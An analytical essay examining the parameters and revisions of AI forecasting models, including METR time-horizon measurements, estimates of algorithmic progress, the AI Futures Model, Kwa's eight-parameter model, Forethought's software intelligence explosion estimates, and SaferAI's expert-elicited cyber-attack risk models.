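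By September, METR was assessing new models in other ways. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments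 less well than people did. A single time horizon for "AI" was always a simplification, and more varied tasks make it a worse one. Anyone using a number from version 1.1 should now check it against the November measurements.

### From 16 hours to a working year

Forecasters often extend the trend to some length of task that they consider important. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends it to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. If a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

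$$\log_2\frac{2000}{16}=\log_2 125\approx 7.0$$

At four months per doubling, this takes 2.3 years from May 2026, or until September 2028. At seven months, it takes 4.1 years, or until June 2030. METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 207 days give 1.7, 2.5 and 3.9 years.

The starting value matters too, though less. At four months per doubling, the wait is 2.6 years from 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, and 1.7 years from 55 hours, the top. So a sixfold uncertainty about today's best model moves the date by less than a year, while the choice between doubling times of four and seven months moves it by almost two years. The date ranges in *The Customer Is the Builder* are too narrow because they reflect only which models are in the fit and leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks.

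Kwa and colleagues calculated that time horizons would exceed a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, horizons would grow from 16 hours in May 2026 to 167 hours by mid-2027, about a year before the start of that range.

These calculations all assume a constant doubling time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but was very unsure of that share. The assessment covers one company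 and measures progress with an index of benchmark results, so a forecaster can't simply halve the doubling time of time horizons.

The estimate's provenance is also unusually poor because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A registry can record the estimate's source, date and interval, but readers can't check how METR arrived at it.

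Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to measure what AI can do in a company, but a weaker objection to the measurements themselves, because METR had warned that its tasks were much tidier than most real work. A forecaster who needs the length of real tasks that AI can complete has to add a parameter for the gap between that length and METR's time horizon, and Naam's data suggest that this gap is growing.

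### Three rates of algorithmic progress

Most of the differences between published time horizons have a known cause, but it is harder to explain why estimates of algorithmic progress, the input that Cotra got most wrong, differ.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a factor of about 6, with a range of 1 to 50, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave 16 to 60. Over two years, a factor of 3 a year reduces the computation needed to 1/9, a factor of 16 to 1/256, and a factor of 60 to 1/3,600. If physical computation also grows by a factor of 5 a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 15 a year using the estimate of 3, and 300 using the estimate of 60.

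Much of this gap comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well language models released from 2012 to 2023 predict text. The December estimates are based on performance on benchmarks, including mathematics and programming problems. Developers can greatly improve a model's benchmark results by using better data or by training it further after it has learned to predict text, but these changes may hardly affect how well it predicts text. Later estimates also cover more recent years, and as Alexander noted, efficiency seems to improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

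The MIRI researcher's estimate is for catching up, which means reaching a level of performance that an earlier model has already reached. The saving can be much bigger for followers than for leaders, because a follower can train a small model on a larger one's answers, while a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. The catch-up rate is therefore the one to use for estimating when a small company could reproduce today's best model. Using it to forecast when the largest developers will reach a new capability would probably give dates that are much too early.

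The two December estimates are closer in subject, and their disagreement is at least partly real. But Epoch AI's range contains most of the MIRI researcher's, so they disagree less than their central values suggest. A range of 1 to 50 allows for anything from no progress to a halving of the requirement about every two months, which mainly shows that the available data can't settle the question. The most helpful experiment would be to train models with old and new methods at several scales and compare the results, but developers rarely run it, and those that do have little reason to publish it.

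By contrast, Ho and colleagues' 95% interval, a halving every 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, well below the MIRI researcher's 16. The two sets of numbers describe different quantities, so they don't necessarily conflict. A registry should therefore have separate entries for text prediction, benchmark performance at the frontier, and catching up. Merging them into one row with a range of 1 to 60 would hide the most useful information, and a timelines model that drew values at random from that range would mix estimates of different quantities.

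### What a version note is for

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, and gives an interval that helps readers judge whether a change in the estimate is important. Epoch AI's 2025 projection uses a factor of 4.6, which gives about a third less compute after five years. But the five-year result varies by a factor of 7.6 across the dashboard's interval, so the difference between the two rates is not evidence that growth has sped up.

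An uncertainty interval doesn't show when a definition has changed, as it did when Epoch AI changed its definition of frontier models. A version note should therefore record whether a number changed because of new data, a new definition or a corrected mistake. New data may call for a new forecast. After a correction, the user should also revisit forecasts that used the old value. After a change of definition, the user has to decide whether the number still measures the right quantity for the forecast.

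METR's page has a log that lists the date on which METR added each model, as well as the correction of 3 March. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so anyone who copied its time horizon during the next eleven days has the uncorrected value, which could be as high as 15 hours instead of 12. METR also keeps the results from the first version available next to the current ones, so a user can compare two models within one version. Its published data and code let outsiders such as Nguyen and Fithian test the method.

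The log doesn't cover every outdated figure. In August 2026, the page's answers to common questions still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the first version, although METR had raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

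## The parameter tables of timelines and takeoff models

Timelines and takeoff models combine time horizons and growth rates with many quantities that nobody has measured. A timelines model estimates when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves after that, when AI itself does much of the research. Modelers usually publish their default values and let readers change them.

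### Davidson's playground and GATE

Tom Davidson released his takeoff model, the successor to Cotra's, in 2023, while at Open Philanthropy. Its main addition is a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in AI research and chip design, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still. One input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, and a smaller gap makes the takeoff more sudden.

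According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the institute programmed the model and built a public website where anyone can change the inputs and see new graphs and tables. The site also has a mathematical description, a summary of 10,000 Monte Carlo samples and a sensitivity analysis that Epoch AI calls superficial. Epoch AI ran the Monte Carlo analysis again with a more aggressive distribution for one input, the computation needed to automate every task with 2022 algorithms. Crox later cut this input by more than three orders of magnitude. Publishing both runs is a good way to handle a disputed entry, because readers can see how much the forecast depends on it.

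Epoch AI's own model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), has a similar website. GATE calculates how a planner who wanted to maximise people's consumption over time would divide the world's output between AI and everything else. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and that the software can fail to find the right solution for some settings. It advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result jumps. The documentation describes each parameter only briefly and leaves the reasoning to a technical paper, so someone moving a slider doesn't see why the default was chosen.

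### Thirty-three parameters and two sets of values

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

The model first extends METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches the level an automated coder is assumed to need. This gives the effective compute at which AI can do all coding tasks, and a curve gives the share it can do with less effective compute. Human and AI programmers and the compute available for experiments determine how many experiments a company can run. Multiplying that number by "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives total research effort. More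 effort makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute, and the calculation repeats.

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original time-horizon paper, counted 33 parameters in the model. The model's builders wrote that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The values based on data include METR's measurements. The guesses include how fast research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the present speed.

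Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the builders, each published their own set of values with reasons. One of their largest disagreements was over the time horizon an automated coder needs, which Kokotajlo put at 3 years and Lifland at about 125 years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years of progress at 5.5 months per doubling. Both values are hard to check, since nobody has tested an AI on a task that takes a person even 3 years. Kwa asked what a 3-year time horizon would mean. It might require the AI to do a 3-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get, or with less.

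Each author also adjusted the model's output before stating a forecast. Lifland's values gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. "Lifland's forecast" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which date they mean.

Kwa had trouble following the documentation despite the written reasons. He couldn't find all the equations in one place or an index of the variables, and the summary he had an AI write left some terms undefined. He understood the model only after talking to its builders for about an hour, and then posted his own summary. One of the builders asked whether readers would prefer one big table of equations and another of symbols. Those two tables seem like the minimum for a model with 33 parameters.

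### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The most influential of these parameters has an awkward name, the doubling difficulty growth factor. It determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

$$T_n=d\,\frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q}\qquad (q\neq 1)$$

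and if q is 1, they take nd. A q below 1 makes growth superexponential, meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks. The AI Futures Model applies the factor to effective compute, but calendar time shows the effect more simply. Suppose AI starts with an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, and the first doubling takes four months.

| Growth factor q | Time until a 1-year horizon | Time until a 3-year horizon |
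| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.0 | 3.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.1 | 5.9 years | 7.5 years |

With q at 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years, when steady doubling would still have it below one working year. Kwa found that changing q alone in the full model could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He argues in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to settle q's value. Kokotajlo's own test showed a smaller but still large effect. Replacing his accelerating trend with steady doubling, and changing nothing else, moved his date from 2029 to 2034.

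Kwa also noticed that the factor affected the takeoff, although time horizons are supposed to matter only for the first milestone. The time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than 4 as he raised q from 0.90 to 1.00. To find the cause, Brendan Halstead, another of the model's builders, delayed the automated coder to about the start of 2040 in two ways, once by raising q and once by lengthening the current doubling time. The takeoff lasted about four years and two months both times. So q probably lengthens the takeoff mostly by delaying its start, because compute grows more slowly in the model's later decades. This effect would not be visible in a sensitivity analysis that reported only the final date.

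The earlier model behind *AI 2027* also used accelerating growth. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, objected in 2025 that the curve had little supporting evidence and largely fixed the forecast in advance. The formula supports the second point, because with q at 0.9, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first one, however short the starting time horizon.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still include accelerating growth in the new model, though users can turn it off. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and that a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches that point because it gives a finite time horizon on every date. This is a good reason to expect doubling times to shorten at some point, but it doesn't show that they have started to, or that they will shorten smoothly.

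They did accept that the old model wrongly left out diminishing returns to software research, and that a programming error exaggerated how much the AI systems of the next few years would speed up research. With Lifland's median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. About two years of that five-year difference come from new parameter values and lower projections of compute and staff, and the other three come from changes to the model's structure.

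### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa's alternative, published in February 2026, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. It has two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}\,S^{\,1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, and their product is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how fast f rises after that.

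| Input | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of research returns, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns to labour and compute, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
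| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

A reader can check the result on paper. Raising the automated share from f₀ to f₁ requires effective compute to grow by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left[\frac{1}{v}\left(\ln\frac{f_1}{1-f_1}-\ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\right)\right]$$

Getting from 50% to 99% takes a factor of about 1,000 if 1/v is 1.5, and about 240 million if it is 4.2. Effective compute initially grows 5 × 2.6 = 13 times a year. At that rate, these factors take 2.7 and 7.5 years. Starting from 25% and using the slowest value gives 9.3 years. The simple calculation therefore puts 99% automation somewhere between late 2028 and 2035. The full model adds effects in both directions, since automation speeds up research while improvements get harder to find and compute growth slows. Its median is 2032. (Kwa's summary puts it in late 2032 and his list of observations in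 mid-2032.)

The date is most sensitive to 1/v and β. According to Kwa, it would move past 2036 only if both were high. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

That conclusion is too strong for a model Kwa built in about 15 hours. He calls his inputs educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around. He names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties, but his list gives it a single value, a fivefold gain per year, with no range. If software efficiency only tripled each year, the slowest case above would take 11.6 years instead of 9.3. He can't test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

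### Few parameters or many

Kwa argues that a complex model can be more accurate but is harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and easier to overfit. A short table helps most when someone disagrees with the result. A critic who thinks 2032 is too early has only a few numbers to dispute and can easily find the most important ones. With 33 parameters, finding the ones that matter may take hours. The AI Futures Model's interface partly solves this problem, with five main sliders for the most influential parameters and an advanced menu for the others.

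The count of eight leaves out the values that Kwa built into his equations. For example, the AI Futures Model has a parameter for how well labour can make up for a shortage of compute, or the reverse. Kwa's formula fixes this parameter at a value which implies that a company with unlimited compute would make unlimited progress with the same staff. Lifland considered that implausible. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant years, so the choice hardly affects the date. He is probably right, but someone who saw only the eight-row table wouldn't know about the disagreement.

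Some questions need the longer parameter table. Kwa's model has no separate parameter for research taste, and AI never automates all of the research in it, so he uses it only for timelines. The AI Futures Project later used its own model to estimate how much policies that restrict compute would slow progress, which requires more detail about how companies use compute. To estimate the date of near-complete automation, I'd start with Kwa's model and add a parameter only if it changed the estimate.

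Kwa notes that the two models give similar dates despite their different structures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he took some of his ranges from earlier models and designed his post-2030 compute projection to imitate the one in the AI Futures Model.

### How Forethought got from 1.4 to 1.2

Almost all of these models need a value for the returns to software research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. AI that does research can accelerate its own progress if these returns are high, but if they are low, progress slows as the easy improvements run out.

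Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate these returns in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI has replaced every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that compute stops growing. Their table has three main parameters.

| Parameter | Median | Range |
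| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 8 times | 2 to 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | not stated | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

The model also has a fourth, less important input for the diminishing returns to adding researchers who work in parallel. With these values, it gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do.

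Davidson and Houlden show how they arrived at r, which makes it possible to test each step.

| Step | Running estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's estimate from the training efficiency of image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
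| Researchers can't pick easy improvements at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large adjustments nearly cancel. The second step doubles the estimate, as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from experiments on small AI systems and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final r to 1.0, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. The fifth step relies on OpenAI's 16-month halving time for image classification, which Cotra also started from and which proved too slow for harder tasks. Leaving this step out would raise r to about 2.1.

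The stated 60% probability that progress accelerates follows directly from the range. Davidson and Houlden set the bounds at a third of the median and three times the median, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so

$$P(r>1)=\frac{\ln 3.6}{\ln 9}\approx 58\%$$

If r had a median of 2.1 and equally wide bounds, the probability that it exceeds 1 would be 84%. Changing r has a more modest effect on speed. Each doubling of software takes 2^{p(1/r−1)} times as long as the one before, where p is about 0.3 in the median case. At first, each doubling takes 3% less time if r is 1.2, 14% less if it is 3.6, and 37% more if it is 0.4.

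### Three models in one row

Kwa's table has no entry for the returns, but they follow from his exponents. Calling the combined contribution of labour and compute R, and ignoring the small starting value, his first equation gives

$$S^{\beta}=\beta\int R\,dt$$

Each doubling of the total research done so far therefore gives 1/β doublings of software efficiency, between 1 and 3.3 for Kwa's range. But R already includes diminishing returns. If labour and compute grow steadily together, each doubling of both gives (α+ζ)/β doublings of efficiency, between 0.8 and 3.3. If only labour grows, each doubling gives α/β, between 0.1 and 1.2. These ranges combine the most extreme values of each exponent, so the likely ranges are narrower.

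GATE uses the same kind of equation, with research spending as the input. It starts from returns of 1.25 for research labour, based on data from several fields, including computer vision and chess programs. It then multiplies the relevant exponent by 0.35, because a 1% increase in spending buys much less than 1% more research labour. That lowers the returns to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44.

The printed table of GATE's inputs gives a different default for the exponent, 0.0625, which lies outside the table's own range of 0.14 to 1. The explanation below the table gives 0.14. This must be the intended value, because a constant in another row, 0.0307, was calculated from the exponent, and the calculation works only with 0.14. A reader who used the table's default would get returns of 0.2, less than half the intended value. The table also puts yearly spending on software research at $5 billion and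 the limit to software efficiency at 10,000, while the headings in the explanation put them at $10 billion and 100,000.

| Estimate | What doubles on the input side | How it measures software | Doublings of software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa, labour and compute | Both inputs | Efficiency | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Kwa, labour only | Labour, with fixed compute | Efficiency | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Cumulative labour, with fixed compute | Efficiency and capability | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
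| GATE, labour | Research labour | Efficiency | 1.25 |
| GATE, spending | Dollars | Efficiency | 0.44 |

The 1.2 and the 1.25 are close but measure different things. Davidson and Houlden count a gain in capability as an increase in the number of AI copies, and by their estimate one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of software. Halving their figure to remove that step gives about 0.6 doublings of efficiency, with a range of 0.2 to 1.8. This rough conversion makes their estimate comparable with Kwa's returns to labour alone, and the two ranges mostly overlap.

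GATE's 1.25 was estimated from a period when compute was growing, so it needs the other adjustments before it can go in the same row. Applying Davidson and Houlden's factors for improvements after training, fixed compute, fixed hardware and worsening returns reduces it to about 0.5. The result is close to their 0.6 because both estimates started from Epoch AI research and used the same adjustments, so they aren't independent.

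The boundary between acceleration and slowdown also changes with the units. It is 1 in Davidson and Houlden's units and 0.5 when software means training efficiency alone. Someone who converted the 1.2 to 0.6 but kept the boundary at 1 would wrongly conclude that progress slows down. Kwa's model has no such fixed boundary, because AI adds to research only through the share of tasks it can do, however many copies are running.

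The AI Futures Model has a related input, a difficulty exponent with a median of about 0.315. This is near the bottom of Kwa's range for β and gives 3.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. The 3.2 is comparable to Kwa's range of 1 to 3.3 for R, because research effort in the AI Futures Model already includes taste and diminishing returns. It would look extremely optimistic if compared with the 1.2.

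### The revisions of April and August 2026

The builders of the AI Futures Model planned to revise their forecasts every quarter. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's August revision moved their forecasts only slightly earlier but changed more of the model than the April update did.

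| Revision | Change | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | METR's version 1.1 replaces its first version | Revised measurement |
| April | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 join the trend | New data |
| April | Doubling time falls from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) | New data and reanalysis |
| April | Kokotajlo's required time horizon falls from 3 years to 1 | Judgement |
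| August | Coding speed and revenue join time horizons as ways to date the automated coder | New model form |
| August | Lifland's rate of improvement in AI research taste rises from 2.1 to 2.3 | New, unpublished data |
| August | The model stops treating current progress as if people did all the research | Correction |
| August | Forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible progress | New definition |

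Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from 3 years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He was responding to evidence, but no measurement showed that one year was enough, and another forecaster could have been just as impressed and kept the estimate at 3 years. Opus 4.6 also made the measured trend steeper, which brought his forecast forward further.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If the time horizon doubles steadily from 70 minutes, it takes 12.3 doublings to reach 3 years, or 68 months at the old rate. The faster doubling time cuts this to 49 months, and the lower requirement then cuts it to 43. So about three-quarters of the reduction comes from the doubling time, and the rest from the changed judgement about the requirement. But the split depends on the growth factor, q. In the earlier table, lowering the requirement from 3 years to 1 saves about two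 months if q is 0.9 and about 18 months if q is 1.1.

Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update mentions no change to his required time horizon. He requires a much longer horizon than Kokotajlo does, which leaves more doublings to go, so each month cut from the doubling time moves his date further.

By August, the group preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If U is the uplift now, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait is

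$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for the current uplift U, 20 for the required uplift U* and five months for d. They give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. The required uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon of many years, but the current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. Setting U to 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and setting it to 4 moves the date to September 2027.

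The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is the geometric mean of a later survey, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project adjusted the result to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

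Forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the dates first, but Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift values. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The three methods also share most of the same underlying model. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

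Until August, the group hadn't made clear whether it was predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, although some members had explicitly assumed the second. In August it adopted the second definition and edited its supplementary materials to match. The August dates are therefore forecasts for a world without new government restrictions, and a difference between an April date and an August date doesn't necessarily reflect a change of mind.

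Neither revision updated the projections of compute and staff. Halstead noted in August that they dated from the previous December, and that he now expected companies to invest more in AI than the projections assumed. He took this into account when he adjusted his own forecast, but the model still uses the December projections by default.

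## Cyber-attack risk models with inputs elicited from experts

The builders of the AI Futures Model had to choose new values at every revision. Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, designed models that should need fewer such choices, because most of the uncertain inputs depend on how well AI systems do on a public benchmark. A new benchmark score gives new values for these inputs without another round of expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) tested the idea on a single input. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) then set out the full method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

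### From a scenario to expected damage

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The published categories allow 560 combinations, of which the team kept nine, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seems likely to help with. In one scenario, criminals in the middle of a five-level skill scale attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

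Each scenario has four kinds of input, which the team calls risk factors:

$$H(b)=N(b)\times A(b)\times P(b)\times D(b)$$

H is the expected damage per year in dollars, N the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from each success. All of them can change with b, the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI can solve. As in Carlsmith's chain, P is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack.

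The team first estimates a baseline value for each input, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. The figures come from government agencies, police, security companies and news reports, and mostly date from before many attackers used AI. A specialist then reviews each baseline model. To test whether reviewers would notice bad entries, the team sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test was very small, but anyone who keeps a parameter list could copy it.

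The baseline will be hard to keep current. Ransom payments and other costs fluctuate from year to year, and Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may already mislead. But newer crime statistics include attacks in which criminals used AI, so adding the estimated effect of AI to a baseline built from them would count part of that effect twice.

Next, the team picked an indicator for each input. It looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. A benchmark had to be respected, relevant and hard enough that the best AI systems still scored well below the maximum. The team also considered uplift studies, which compare how people do with and without AI, but their results apply to one AI system and soon go out of date, whereas anyone can rerun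 a benchmark cheaply.

Experts then estimate each input at about five levels of benchmark performance, and Monte Carlo sampling combines their answers. Each sample uses only one expert's answers, which avoids the mixing of experts' views that weakened Bates's results. An entry in such a model therefore combines the latest benchmark score with the experts' mapping from scores to values, and the two go out of date separately.

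### One input, from 25% upwards

The pilot study covered the probability that a criminal group that has got past a large company's first defences succeeds in making and deploying malware against it. Professional forecasters had put the baseline at 25%. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by the fastest human team's solving time. Murray and colleagues chose five of its tasks, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked what the probability would be if it were the hardest task the AI could solve.

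The team invited 20 specialists, and nine came to the two-hour online workshop. Two left after an hour, and the team excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five to discuss their answers in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise. Discussion could change an answer a lot. For example, one expert's answer for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%.

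The study includes the individual answers, and the averages below come from the revised ones.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI (baseline) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |

The best AI systems of the time could reliably solve most tasks of up to about half an hour, which gave a probability of 30–35%. If no other input changed, expected damage would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline. The probability rises unevenly as the score increases further. Group A's average jumped to 58% for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest team about four hours. Several experts said the last two tasks were much more complex than the others. For an AI that saturates Cybench, the estimated probability is 40–65%, which would make expected damage 1.6 to 2.6 times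 the baseline.

The user can move from one of these values to the next without any new judgement, by entering the new score and reading the value off the curve. But the upper end of the curve is weakly supported. Only five people answered for the 123-minute task, and two of them gave it a lower probability than they gave the 42-minute task, although an AI that can solve the harder task should normally be able to solve both. One explained that the longer task seemed tedious and took less creativity.

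### When the benchmark runs out

Once an AI system solves every task, the curve assigns the same 40–65% to every later system, however much more it can do. The entry then looks up to date even though it no longer reflects improvements in capability. It would be safer to treat the saturated value as a lower bound, as with METR's "at least 16 hours".

Cybench was quickly nearing saturation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% early in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55–60% by October. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% in the summer of 2026. BountyBench was further from saturation, since the best score the team used was 12.5%. Replacing a saturated benchmark takes a lot of work because the experts' answers refer to particular tasks and don't carry over to new ones. According to Murray and colleagues, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know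 both AI and the relevant field.

Even before saturation, it isn't always clear which score to enter. AI systems don't solve tasks in exact order of difficulty, so someone has to convert the percentage of tasks solved into a position on the scale. The method asks experts to imagine an AI that solves the task more than 90% of the time. But in the nine finished risk models, the score is the hardest task an AI can complete in a single attempt. An AI that succeeds half the time could therefore get a value meant for a much more reliable one.

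### Nine experts and five invented ones

For the ransomware scenario with small companies, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario has ten inputs with five benchmark levels each, so each expert estimated 50 values. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again. To save work, the team left out any probability that was already at least 85% in the baseline.

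The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their answers were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. So a narrow interval may reflect the expert's temperament more than the evidence. A few answers look like mistakes. For example, one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

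Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Anyone who copies a number from these models needs to know whether it came from human experts or from Claude.

On the ransomware scenario, which both human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were up to 70% lower. Three quantities are multiplied together, so halving each would cut the total to an eighth. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, possibly because they were all the same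 model. In earlier tests, the model's answers had resembled those of the more cautious human experts, so using it to fill in the other eight scenarios in effect favours their side of a disagreement among experts.

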